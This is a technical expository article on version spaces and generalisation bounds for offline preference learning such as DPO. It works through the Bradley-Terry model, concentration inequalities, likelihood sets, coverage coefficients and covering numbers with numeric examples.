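# Version Spaces of Policies in Offline Preference Learning: From Small Empirical Loss to Small Population Loss

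## Preference data, losses and version spaces

Preference learning trains a language model on comparisons. A person, or another model, reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one, and a training algorithm then adjusts the model until its probabilities agree with the marks. A version space, an older idea from machine learning, is the set of all candidates in some class that are consistent with the data so far. Theoretical work uses both ideas to study what a finite set of comparisons can guarantee about the trained model. In *Direct Nash Optimization*, Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024) define a set of every policy that their algorithm might return. They describe its members as having "a small empirical loss", which implies, by standard arguments, a small loss on new data. Having a small loss is easily confused with answering prompts well, which is a separate question.

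### One prompt, two responses

A prompt $x$ is drawn from a distribution $\rho$, such as users' questions to a chatbot. A policy $\pi(y \mid x)$, here a language model, assigns a probability to each possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$. Two sampling policies, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, write one response each. They may be the same model sampled twice, as in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025), or one may be a stronger teacher model. A labeller picks the better response, labelled $y_w$ (the winner), and the other is labelled $y_l$ (the loser). Repeating this process $n$ times independently produces the dataset.

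The learner also has a policy class and a reference policy. The policy class $\Pi$ is the set of policies from which the algorithm may choose. It contains roughly every policy that a given network can express and that the training procedure does not rule out. Agarwal and colleagues count early stopping as a restriction of this kind, since a model that trains only briefly cannot move far from its starting weights. The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed policy, usually the model before preference training. The loss compares the new policy's probabilities with those of the reference policy.

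The reference policy appears in the loss, while the sampling policies determine which responses the data contain. They are easy to confuse because they coincide in the simplest pipeline. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) describe sampling both responses from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and then collecting labels. They also note that practitioners would like to reuse public datasets, whose responses came from some other model. If that model is unavailable, they fit a reference policy to the winning responses, which reduces the mismatch between the reference and sampling policies without removing it.

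### The Bradley-Terry model and the DPO loss

The usual model of the label is the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that each response has a hidden score, or reward, $r^\star(x,y)$, and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^\star(x,y_1) - r^\star(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal rewards give each response an even chance of being preferred, and a difference of $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$ gives the response with the higher reward a 75% chance. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves these probabilities unchanged, so comparisons can identify rewards only up to a constant for each prompt. The model also cannot represent cycles. If labellers prefer $a$ to $b$, $b$ to $c$ and $c$ to $a$, no assignment of rewards reproduces their choices. *Statistical Learning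 Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) considers this kind of failure, where the log-odds of the preferences cannot be written as a difference of rewards.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, starts from an objective that earlier methods pursued with reinforcement learning: maximise expected reward, minus $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one distribution lies from another) between the new policy and the reference policy. A large $\beta$ keeps the new policy close to the reference. The objective has an exact solution,

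$$\pi^\star(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r^\star(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x),$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r^\star(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^\star(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The term with $Z(x)$, which nobody can compute for a language model, is the same for both responses, and it cancels in the difference. What remains is a prediction of the label in terms of the policy alone, and DPO fits it by maximum likelihood. The loss of one comparison is

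$$\ell(\pi; x, y_w, y_l) = -\log \sigma\!\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right).$$

Suppose the reference policy gives responses A and B a probability of 0.20 each, and the labeller prefers A. A real model gives whole responses much smaller probabilities, but only the ratios matter. A new policy gives A 0.30 and B 0.10. The ratios to the reference are 1.5 and 0.5, and the difference of their logarithms is $\ln 3$. With $\beta = 1$, the policy's implied probability that A wins is $\sigma(\ln 3) = 0.75$, and the loss is $-\ln 0.75 \approx 0.288$. If the labeller had preferred B, the loss would have been $-\ln 0.25 \approx 1.386$. The reference policy itself implies a probability of 0.5 and has a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ on every comparison. With $\beta = 0.1$, the new policy would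 imply only a 53% chance that A wins, so when $\beta$ is small the policy must move further from the reference to imply the same preference.

### Empirical, population and excess loss

The empirical loss is the average over the collected comparisons, and the population loss is the expected loss on a fresh one from the same source:

$$\hat L(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\pi; x_i, y_{w,i}, y_{l,i}), \qquad L(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\pi; x, y_w, y_l)\big].$$

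Anyone with the dataset and the model can compute the empirical loss, but the population loss $L$ is an average over a distribution that nobody has in full. A guarantee must still concern $L$, because the purpose of training is to predict preferences outside the dataset. Held-out comparisons give an estimate of $L$ for one finished policy. A guarantee made in advance, for whichever policy the algorithm returns, requires control over the whole policy class.

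Neither loss goes to zero for a good policy when labels are noisy. If 75% of labellers prefer response A in a pair, the best possible predictor assigns A a probability of 0.75, and its expected loss on a fresh label is $-(0.75 \ln 0.75 + 0.25 \ln 0.25) \approx 0.562$. A large network could still drive its empirical loss far below 0.562 by memorising which response won, if each prompt occurred only once in the data.

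Excess loss removes this floor by subtracting the loss of the best predictor. In the example, the reference policy's excess is $0.693 - 0.562 = 0.131$, and a policy that implies a probability of 0.75 has an excess of zero. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, similarly split expected squared loss into excess loss and label noise. The noise does not depend on the predictor, so minimising the total also minimises the excess. In arguments about version spaces, "small loss" nearly always has to mean small excess loss.

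Analyses measure excess loss against different baselines. Agarwal and colleagues subtract the loss of the best policy in $\Pi$, but $\Pi$ may contain no good predictor. If every policy in $\Pi$ implied a probability between 0.4 and 0.6 for A, the best of them would have a loss of about 0.612. Its excess loss would be zero by their measure and 0.050 relative to the best predictor overall.

### Offline, on-policy and batched data

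Rosset and colleagues distinguish learning paradigms by where the comparisons come from. In offline learning, the dataset is fixed before training starts, and the algorithm never samples from the policy it is improving. The original form of DPO works this way. In purely on-policy learning, the algorithm samples from the latest policy, updates immediately on those samples and discards them.

What they call batched on-policy learning lies between the two. In each iteration, the current policy generates a batch of responses as large as a whole dataset. A labeller ranks them, and the algorithm trains on the batch, perhaps for several passes, before the next round of sampling. They acknowledge in a footnote that this uses "on-policy" loosely, since some of the responses may come from a teacher. Each batch stays fixed until its round ends, so each iteration $t$ is an offline problem with its own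 sampling policies $\mu_{1,t}$ and $\mu_{2,t}$, and arguments about offline data apply to it unchanged. The distribution in those arguments changes with each round.

### From Mitchell's version space to a loss threshold

In *Version Spaces*, Mitchell (1977) used the term "version space" for the set of rules that agree with all the training data observed so far. Each new example removes the rules that conflict with it. He discussed the method in connection with Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules in chemical spectroscopy. The lecture slides for his textbook *Machine Learning* use a simpler problem, predicting from the weather whether someone will enjoy a day's sport.

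The wind is strong on all four days. The first day is sunny and warm, with normal humidity, warm water and a forecast of "same", and the answer is yes. The second day differs only in its high humidity, and the answer is again yes. The third day is rainy and cold, with high humidity, warm water and a forecast of "change", and the answer is no. The fourth day is sunny and warm, with high humidity, cool water and a forecast of "change", and the answer is yes. The table shows the predictions of some candidate rules for each day.

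| A good day has ... | Day 1 (yes) | Day 2 (yes) | Day 3 (no) | Day 4 (yes) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| normal humidity | yes | no | | | out on day 2 |
| strong wind | yes | yes | yes | | out on day 3 |
| the forecast "same" | yes | yes | no | no | out on day 4 |
| a sunny sky | yes | yes | no | yes | remains |
| warm air | yes | yes | no | yes | remains |
| a sunny sky and strong wind | yes | yes | no | yes | remains |

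If a rule may require any combination of values for the six attributes, six rules fit all four days. They agree on every day in the data but may disagree on other days. On a warm, rainy day, the rule "sunny sky" predicts no and the rule "warm air" predicts yes, and the four examples don't determine which is right.

Exact consistency breaks down when labels are noisy. Two days with identical weather and opposite answers would eliminate every rule and leave the version space empty. Preference data are full of such conflicts: if 75% of labellers prefer A, two labellers who judge the same pair will disagree 37.5% of the time. Hirsh (1994), in *Generalizing Version Spaces*, accommodated inconsistent data by intersecting version spaces instead of eliminating candidates one example at a time. Reinforcement learning theory took a more statistical route and replaced consistency with a tolerance. For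 policies and a preference loss, the relaxed version space is

$$\hat\Pi_\varepsilon = \Big\{ \pi \in \Pi : \hat L(\pi) \le \min_{\pi' \in \Pi} \hat L(\pi') + \varepsilon \Big\}.$$

Jiang and Xie define such a set for value functions (estimates of future reward), choosing a tolerance just large enough that the set contains the true function with high probability.

A calculation shows why the tolerance cannot be zero. Suppose 100 labellers judge the pair for which the true probability of preferring A is 0.75, and 72 of them prefer A. Four policies imply probabilities of 0.50, 0.72, 0.75 and 0.90 for A, and their empirical losses are about 0.693, 0.593, 0.595 and 0.721. With $\varepsilon = 0$, the version space contains only the policy at 0.72, so sampling error has excluded the correct policy. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it contains the policies at 0.72 and 0.75 and excludes the other two.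 With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, it contains all four. The tolerance needed depends on the amount of data and the size of the policy class, and concentration inequalities are used to bound it.

### Realizability, coverage and concentrability

Realizability is the assumption that the class contains the true function or the target policy. For DPO under the Bradley-Terry model it is simply

$$\pi^\star \in \Pi,$$

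with $\pi^\star$ the exact solution above. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, some policy represents any Bradley-Terry reward up to the constant for each prompt that comparisons cannot identify anyway. That theorem does not place the policy inside the particular class that a network of a given size can express. A relaxed set $\hat\Pi_\varepsilon$ always has members, because something in $\Pi$ comes closest to the data, but without realizability all of them may be poor predictors. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) therefore works with approximate realizability, which lets the class miss the target by a stated amount.

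Coverage concerns the data: how well the distribution that produced them represents the responses that matter for the policy under judgement. At a minimum, the sampling policy $\mu$ must be able to produce whatever the policy $\pi$ produces:

$$\pi(y \mid x) > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \mu(y \mid x) > 0.$$

This is a weak demand, since a response may be possible under $\mu$ and still never turn up in a million samples. The concentrability coefficient puts a number on it. In its simplest form it is the largest ratio of the two probabilities,

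$$C_\pi = \max_{x,y} \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)},$$

and an average squared error under $\pi$ is at most $C_\pi$ times the average squared error under $\mu$. Say that a policy gives some response a probability of 0.40 where the sampling policy gave it 0.02, a ratio of 20, and that all the error sits on that response. An average squared error of 0.001 on the data then becomes 0.02 on the policy's own output. A comparison contains two responses, so in the worst case the ratios multiply, and 20 becomes 400.

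The maximum ratio of probabilities is often too pessimistic. Jiang and Xie point out that the proof needs only the ratio of the two average errors, for errors that functions in the class can make. This ratio can be finite even when the ratio of probabilities is infinite. Rosset and colleagues use a coefficient based on the ratio of average errors.

Guarantees also differ in which policies must have a small coefficient. Single-policy coverage requires the data to represent only the policy the learner wants to compete with, while all-policy coverage requires them to represent every policy in $\Pi$, including bad ones that the algorithm might choose by mistake. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) places DPO among the methods that incur the all-policy coefficient, and treats a bound with only the single-policy coefficient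 as the sign that a method avoids over-optimization. Some dependence on coverage seems unavoidable offline. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves a worst-case lower bound for every purely offline method, and coverage appears explicitly in that bound.

### The three links in a full guarantee

Deriving a guarantee about the policy's own responses from a good fit to the comparisons requires three steps.

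The first step goes from empirical loss to population loss. It depends on the number of comparisons and how rich the class is, and more data of the same kind strengthens it.

The second link goes from population loss to prediction error, the gap between the preference probability that the policy implies and the true one. For DPO's logarithmic loss, the excess loss of a single pair is at least twice the square of this gap, by a form of Pinsker's inequality. In the running example, the reference policy implies a probability of 0.50 and the true probability is 0.75, so twice the squared gap is 0.125, just under the excess loss of 0.131. The loss must be measured as an excess over the best predictor's loss, because raw loss would include the labellers' disagreements, and loss relative to the best policy in a poor class could be zero even if the predictions were wrong.

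The third link leads from prediction error on the data to error on the policy's own responses, and here more comparisons from the same sampling policies may not help. The earlier policy gave A probability 0.30 and B 0.10. A policy that gives A 0.03 and B 0.01 keeps the three-to-one ratio, so the implied preference is still 0.75 and the DPO loss is exactly the same. If the sampling policies only ever wrote A and B, both policies predict every comparison in the population perfectly. But the second policy puts the other 96% of its probability on responses that no labeller has compared, and for those its concentrability coefficient is infinite.

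## How a small empirical loss becomes a small population loss

A policy may fit the collected comparisons because it predicts preferences well or by luck, and in a large enough class some policy nearly always fits by luck. Concentration inequalities quantify this risk by bounding how far the average of independent samples is likely to stray from its expected value. The results below assume $n$ independent comparisons and a finite policy class of size $|\Pi|$, chosen before anyone sees the data. Logarithms are natural. The running example has a million policies, 10,000 comparisons and a permitted failure probability $\delta$ of 0.05.

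### Policies with no errors on the data

The easiest case needs a loss between 0 and 1 that some policy can bring to zero. The DPO loss never reaches zero, so we count ranking errors instead. A comparison has loss 1 if the policy's implied probability favours the losing response, and 0 otherwise. If labellers never contradict one another and some policy in $\Pi$ ranks every pair as they do, the version space is the set of policies with no errors on the data, which is Mitchell's original definition.

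Take a single policy whose population loss is above some level $\lambda$. A loss that never exceeds 1 cannot average more than the probability that it is positive, so this policy errs on a fresh comparison with probability greater than $\lambda$. Its chance of surviving all $n$ comparisons without an error is

$$\Pr\big[\hat L(\pi) = 0\big] \le (1-\lambda)^n \le e^{-\lambda n}.$$

The class contains at most $|\Pi|$ such policies. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events occurs is no more than the sum of their probabilities, so the chance that any bad policy survives is at most $|\Pi| e^{-\lambda n}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\lambda$ gives the result. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy with zero empirical loss satisfies

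$$L(\pi) \le \frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

In the running example, $\log(10^6/0.05) \approx 16.8$ and the bound is about 0.0017. A policy that ranked all 10,000 pairs correctly will misrank at most about 17 in every 10,000 new pairs. The bound depends on the size of the class only through its logarithm, so a class a thousand times larger would raise the bound to just 0.0024.

Haussler (1988), in *Quantifying Inductive Bias*, makes this argument for version spaces of finite classes. An earlier conference paper, *Quantifying the inductive bias in concept learning* (Haussler, 1986), points out that the guarantee holds for any consistent hypothesis in the space, however the learner found it. This is why theorists like version spaces, as they don't have to analyse the optimiser provided that its output lies in the set. They also apply the same reasoning to value functions, with Bellman error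 (the mismatch between value estimates at successive steps) in place of ranking error.

### Why the bound must cover the whole class

Jiang and Xie start their account of learning theory from a weaker statement, Hoeffding's inequality for one hypothesis chosen in advance. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its empirical and population error rates differ by at most $\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)/(2n)}$, or 0.0136 with the numbers above. The inequality doesn't apply to the policy that training returns, because training picked that policy for its low loss on these same comparisons.

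Suppose a million policies rank pairs by independent coin flips, so that each has a population loss of 0.5. On 20 comparisons, each policy has less than a one-in-a-million chance of ranking every pair correctly, but the chance that at least one of them does is about 61%. When that happens, the version space contains a policy that is no better than guessing. This is consistent with Haussler's bound, which is 0.84 at $n = 20$ and so does not rule out a loss of 0.5. With 10,000 comparisons, the chance that at least one of the million policies ranks every pair correctly is below $10^{-3000}$.

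A uniform bound removes the difficulty because it holds for all policies at once, including any policy chosen using the data. The version space is random because it depends on the sample, but with probability $1-\delta$ it lies inside a fixed set, the set of policies whose population loss is below the bound.

Held-out comparisons also avoid the selection problem. The finished policy is fixed given the training data, so the single-hypothesis inequality applies to it on fresh comparisons. If a developer uses the held-out set to choose among 100 checkpoints, the selection problem returns on a smaller scale, and $\log 100$ enters the bound.

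### Small losses, and fast and slow rates

Training seldom ends at exactly zero. For a policy with population loss $L(\pi)$, the multiplicative Chernoff bound limits the chance that its empirical loss comes out much too low:

$$\Pr\big[\hat L(\pi) \le (1-\eta)L(\pi)\big] \le e^{-\eta^2 n L(\pi)/2}, \qquad 0 < \eta < 1.$$

With $\eta = 1/2$, a policy shows less than half of its population loss with probability at most $e^{-nL(\pi)/8}$. If $L(\pi)$ is at least $8\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$, that probability is at most $\delta/|\Pi|$, and a union bound covers all policies of this kind. The remaining policies have a population loss below $8\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$ already. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy in the class satisfies

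$$L(\pi) \le 2\hat L(\pi) + \frac{8\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The second term is about 0.0134 in the running example. A policy that misranks 50 of the 10,000 pairs has an empirical loss of 0.005 and a population loss of at most 0.0234.

The 8 is an artefact of fixing $\eta$ at one half. Choosing $\eta$ separately for each policy gives

$$L(\pi) - \hat L(\pi) \le \sqrt{\frac{2L(\pi)\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

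The right-hand side is at most $L(\pi)/2 + \log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$, so a 2 can replace the 8. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, use an inequality of this sharper form to bound squared differences between preference models on the population by those on the data.

Hoeffding's inequality with a union bound gives a gap that ignores the size of the loss:

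$$L(\pi) \le \hat L(\pi) + \sqrt{\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{2n}},$$

which is $\hat L(\pi) + 0.029$ here. The table compares the resulting upper bounds on population loss.

| Empirical loss | Chernoff with $\eta = 1/2$ | Chernoff with $\eta$ chosen per policy | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.013 | 0.003 | 0.029 |
| 0.01 | 0.033 | 0.018 | 0.039 |
| 0.10 | 0.213 | 0.120 | 0.129 |
| 0.30 | 0.613 | 0.333 | 0.329 |

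The advantage at the top of the table arises because the empirical loss varies less from sample to sample when errors are rare. Over 10,000 comparisons, its standard deviation is 0.005 for a policy that errs half the time and 0.0003 for one that errs once in a thousand. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest possible variance whatever the error rate.

The difference grows with the sample. An error that shrinks like $1/n$ has a fast rate, and one that shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ has a slow rate. To guarantee a population loss of 0.001 for policies with no errors on the data, Haussler's bound needs about 17,000 comparisons and Hoeffding's needs 8.4 million. Foster and Krishnamurthy (2021), in *Efficient First-Order Contextual Bandits*, quote a classical bound that connects the two rates. If $L^\star$ is the loss of the best policy in the class, then the expected excess of the policy with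 the lowest empirical loss is, up to constants, at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{L^\star \log|\Pi|}{n}} + \frac{\log|\Pi|}{n}.$$

When $L^\star$ is zero only the fast term is left, and when $L^\star$ is a fixed positive number the slow term dominates.

If a quarter of preference labels go against the majority, even the best possible ranking has a loss of 0.25, so a bound of twice the empirical loss is useless. The fast rate is still available, but for the distance between the policy's implied preference probabilities and the true ones.

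### Noisy labels and the likelihood set

Let $P_\pi(z \mid x, y_1, y_2)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ implies for the label $z$, through the sigmoid in the DPO loss. Assume realizability in the sense that some policy $\pi^\star$ in $\Pi$ implies the true probabilities $P^\star$. Write $\Lambda(\pi) = n\hat L(\pi)$ for the total log loss on the data, which is the negative log-likelihood of the labels. The likelihood set contains every policy whose total is within a threshold $\tau$ of the lowest:

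$$\hat\Pi = \Big\{\pi \in \Pi : \Lambda(\pi) \le \min_{\pi' \in \Pi} \Lambda(\pi') + \tau\Big\}, \qquad \tau = \log(|\Pi|/\delta).$$

It is a relaxed version space with a tolerance of $\tau/n$ per comparison, 0.0017 in the running example.

**The set contains the truth.** Consider the ratio of the likelihood of the labels under a fixed policy $\pi$ to their likelihood under $\pi^\star$. It equals $e^{\Lambda(\pi^\star) - \Lambda(\pi)}$, so it is large when $\pi$ fits the sample better than the truth does. Its expected value is 1. For one comparison,

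$$\sum_z P^\star(z)\,\frac{P_\pi(z)}{P^\star(z)} = \sum_z P_\pi(z) = 1,$$

and independence carries this over to the product. Markov's inequality says that a non-negative quantity with mean 1 reaches $|\Pi|/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta/|\Pi|$. A union bound over the class then shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no policy beats $\pi^\star$ by as much as $\log(|\Pi|/\delta)$ in total log loss. That includes the policy with the lowest total, so $\pi^\star$ belongs to $\hat\Pi$.

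**Every member is close to the truth.** The squared Hellinger distance between two distributions over labels is

$$H^2(p,q) = 1 - \sum_z \sqrt{p(z)q(z)}.$$

It is 0 when they are identical and 1 when no label is possible under both. Let $h^2(\pi)$ be the expected squared Hellinger distance between $P_\pi$ and $P^\star$ on a fresh comparison. Now repeat the argument with the square root of the likelihood ratio. For one comparison the expected value is

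$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sqrt{\frac{P_\pi(z)}{P^\star(z)}}\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_z \sqrt{P_\pi(z)P^\star(z)}\right] = 1 - h^2(\pi),$$

and for $n$ comparisons it is $(1-h^2(\pi))^n \le e^{-n h^2(\pi)}$. This has the same form as the survival probability of a bad policy in the noiseless case, with Hellinger distance in place of ranking error. Markov's inequality and a union bound give, for all policies at once with probability at least $1-\delta$,

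$$n\,h^2(\pi) \le \log(|\Pi|/\delta) + \tfrac12\big[\Lambda(\pi) - \Lambda(\pi^\star)\big].$$

For a member of $\hat\Pi$ the bracket is at most $\tau$, since $\Lambda(\pi^\star)$ cannot be below the minimum. Hence

$$h^2(\pi) \le \frac{3\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{2n}.$$

The bound is about 0.0025 in the running example. Each of the two statements fails with probability at most $\delta$, so both hold with probability at least $1-2\delta$.

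**From Hellinger distance to preference probabilities.** If two policies give response A a winning probability of $p$ and $q$, then $(p-q)^2 \le 2H^2$. Every member of the likelihood set therefore satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(P_\pi - P^\star)^2\big] \le \frac{3\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n} \approx 0.0050,$$

where $P_\pi$ and $P^\star$ now stand for the probability that the first response wins. The root-mean-square error is at most about 0.071. If the true probability is 0.75, an error of that size puts the policy's answer near 0.68 or 0.82. For the maximum-likelihood policy alone, the bracket above is zero or negative, so the 3 becomes a 2.

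This argument gives a rate of $1/n$ however noisy the labels are, and it doesn't require the loss to be bounded. The DPO loss has no upper bound (a policy that gives the winning response a probability of 0.001 has a loss of 6.9), so Hoeffding's and Chernoff's inequalities don't apply to it directly. The argument instead uses the square root of the likelihood ratio, whose mean is always at most 1.

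Ye and colleagues reach a similar result in two steps. They hold the prompts and responses fixed and bound the total squared error on the collected pairs, then use a concentration argument to extend the bound to new pairs. The derivation above avoids the second step because it averages over prompts and responses from the start. Their lemma bounds the total squared error of the maximum-likelihood model by $\log(|\Pi|/\delta)$, with their class of preference models in place of $\Pi$. The calculation drops a factor of one half from an exponent, so their argument gives $2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)$ instead, which has the same rate.

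Rosset and colleagues also go from log loss to squared error on the data, and then to squared error on new pairs, with a bound proportional to $\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/N$, where $N$ is their number of comparisons. They take the log-loss step from "standard results" and cite Foster and Krishnamurthy. Their inequality for this step contains the raw log-likelihood, but the next line, which uses Pinsker's inequality, requires the excess log loss. With that correction, the argument is valid. They then convert errors in probability into errors in the policy's log-ratios, which also involves the slope of the sigmoid.

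### Log loss and squared loss

One could instead fit the preference probabilities by least squares. In the worst case this has the same rate as log loss, but Foster and Krishnamurthy found that it can be slower when a nearly perfect policy exists. They studied a learner that predicts each action's loss from past data and takes the action with the lowest prediction. For every $n$ above $10^8$, they constructed a problem with two actions and only two candidate functions, in which the best policy's loss is at most $128/n$. With probability at least one in ten, least squares returns a policy whose excess loss is at least $1/(32\sqrt n)$, which is the slow rate, while fitting by log loss attains the fast rate.

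Hellinger distance shows why, since it is more sensitive than squared error to changes in probabilities near zero. Moving a probability from 0.50 to 0.51 gives the same squared error as moving it from 0 to 0.01, namely 0.0001, but the squared Hellinger distances are 0.00005 and 0.005, a hundredfold difference. If a model assigns probability zero to an event that happens once in a hundred trials, the event is strong evidence against the model, and log loss penalizes the model for it. Foster and Krishnamurthy use a close relative of squared Hellinger distance in their analysis, triangular discrimination, which is the sum over outcomes of $(p-q)^2/(p+q)$ and differs from squared Hellinger distance by at most a constant factor.

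This matters little for pairs on which labellers split fairly evenly, because the squared Hellinger distance is about half the squared error when preference probabilities are near 0.5. It matters more for pairs with an obvious winner. For other preference losses, the relation between excess loss and prediction error depends on the curvature of the loss.

### Choosing the threshold

The threshold $\tau$ controls two things. By the argument above, the true policy drops out of the set with probability at most $|\Pi|e^{-\tau}$, and members satisfy $h^2(\pi) \le [\log(|\Pi|/\delta) + \tau/2]/n$. A larger threshold protects the truth better and lets in worse policies. With the running numbers:

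| Threshold $\tau$ | Bound on the chance of excluding the truth | Largest root-mean-square error of a member |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.058 |
| 16.8 | 0.05 | 0.071 |
| 168 | about $10^{-67}$ | 0.142 |

With a threshold of zero, the version space contains only the maximum-likelihood policies, which usually do not include the true policy. Raising the threshold beyond about 17 adds unnecessary protection against excluding the true policy.

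In the earlier example, 72 of 100 labellers preferred response A, and four policies implied probabilities of 0.50, 0.72, 0.75 and 0.90 for that preference, with 0.75 being correct. Their total log losses exceed the lowest by about 10.0, 0, 0.2 and 12.8. For four policies and $\delta = 0.05$ the threshold is $\log 80 \approx 4.4$, so the set keeps 0.72 and 0.75 and excludes the others. If 18 of 25 labellers had preferred A, the excesses would have been a quarter as large and all four policies would have stayed. With 100 labellers, the guarantee only ensures that members have a squared Hellinger distance below 0.066 from the correct policy. This is looser than the result in this sample, which excluded the policy at 0.50 even though its squared distance is 0.034.

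How much the risk in the first column matters depends on how the set is used. A pessimistic algorithm scores each policy by its worst value over the set, so its guarantee fails if the set excludes the true model. A guarantee about the policy that training returns needs only the distance bound, so a small threshold does not harm it.

### When one dataset serves several iterations

In these bounds, $n$ is the number of independent comparisons. Training for several epochs on the same dataset doesn't change $n$, nor does it weaken a uniform bound, which already covers any policy that the extra epochs might produce. But pairs that share a prompt are not independent. Ye and colleagues, for example, trained a preference model on about 700,000 pairs and deliberately took more than one pair from many prompts. With such data, the safe choice is to average the loss within each prompt and let $n$ be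 the number of prompts.

In an iterative algorithm, each iteration defines a new loss. In Direct Nash Optimization, the policy of iteration $t$ serves as the reference for the next policy and also affects its target. Rosset and colleagues state their theorem for an arbitrary fixed iteration, with a batch collected for that iteration. Once the earlier batches have determined $\pi_t$, the loss is a fixed function and the new batch is independent of it, so the finite-class argument applies unchanged. If the guarantee for each iteration fails with probability at most $\delta/T$, the guarantees for all $T$ iterations hold together with probability at least $1-\delta$, and the logarithm becomes $\log(T|\Pi|/\delta)$. Ten iterations raise it from 16.8 to 19.1 in the running example. The online analysis of Ye and colleagues contains a similar term, $\log(2T|\mathcal P|/\delta)$, where $\mathcal P$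 is their class of preference models.

When iterations reuse one dataset, $\pi_t$ is no longer independent of the comparisons that define the loss of iteration $t+1$, so a bound for a fixed $\pi_t$ does not apply. The bound must instead hold uniformly over all pairs of reference and candidate policies. There are $|\Pi|^2$ pairs, so the logarithm becomes $\log(|\Pi|^2/\delta) \approx 30.6$, nearly twice its former value. The bound has no factor of $T$ because it covers every pair the iterations could visit, however many iterations there are. If the reference and the labels stay the same throughout, as in ordinary DPO, the original bound already covers all iterations.

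The same dependence is easy to overlook within a single proof. Ye and colleagues compare each model with the maximum-likelihood model on new pairs, but take a union bound only over the choice of the first model. The maximum-likelihood model comes from the same data, so here too the union bound should cover pairs of models, which changes only the constant.

Reusing old comparisons leaves a statistical problem that no union bound removes, because the comparisons still come from the old sampling policies. The population loss in the guarantee is an average over those policies' responses, however far the current policy has moved.

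### Infinite classes and covering numbers

A policy with real-valued parameters belongs to an infinite class, for which $\log|\Pi|$ is meaningless. The usual repair is a cover, a finite set of policies such that every policy in $\Pi$ has a neighbour in the set whose loss differs by at most $\gamma$ on every comparison. The covering number $\mathcal N(\gamma)$ is the size of the smallest such set. Apply the Chernoff bound to the cover and then move from each policy to its neighbour. The move costs $\gamma$ on the population side and $2\gamma$ on the empirical side:

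$$L(\pi) \le 2\hat L(\pi) + \frac{8\log(\mathcal N(\gamma)/\delta)}{n} + 3\gamma.$$

Suppose a policy has $d$ parameters between $-1$ and 1, and the loss changes by at most 10 times the largest change in any parameter. For $\gamma = 0.0001$, a grid with 100,000 values per parameter is fine enough, so $\log\mathcal N(\gamma)$ is at most $11.5d$. With ten parameters and 10,000 comparisons, the terms beyond $2\hat L(\pi)$ add up to 0.095. With a thousand parameters they exceed 9, which makes the bound on the population loss useless because that loss cannot exceed 1. Reducing $\gamma$ tenfold adds only 2.3 per parameter to the bound on $\log\mathcal N(\gamma)$, but that bound grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

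A cover that is fine in probability can be coarse in log loss. For example, probabilities of 0.001 and 0.0001 differ by only 0.0009, but their log losses differ by 2.3. Bounding the log-ratios between policies, as Rosset and colleagues do for other reasons, prevents this. Ye and colleagues assume a finite class "for a clear presentation" and note that a bounded covering number would work equally well.

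The Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, an older measure for ranking errors, is the size of the largest set of examples that the class can label in every possible way. Haussler illustrated it with intervals on a line. An interval can pick out any subset of two points, but with three points it can't include the outer two and leave out the middle one, so the dimension is 2 although there are infinitely many intervals. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues showed in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* that a finite dimension is the essential condition for learning at a guaranteed rate whatever the distribution of the data.

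### The size of the class for a neural network

A network stored on a computer belongs to a finite class. With 16 bits per parameter, a model with seven billion parameters has at most $2^{1.12 \times 10^{11}}$ settings, so $\log|\Pi|$ is at most about $7.8 \times 10^{10}$. Rosset and colleagues trained a model of this size on 600,000 prompts in their larger experiment. Dividing $\log|\Pi|$ by the number of prompts gives a bound of about 130,000, which is uninformative because the loss cannot exceed 1.

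Counting policies more carefully would not make the bound small for the full class. A sufficiently large network can memorise which response won in each training pair, and may also be able to rank nearly every other pair backwards. Such a policy has zero empirical loss and a population loss close to 1. If $\Pi$ contains such a policy for every likely dataset, then no small uniform bound over $\Pi$ can hold. The theorem therefore needs a class narrower than the set of all policies the network can express.

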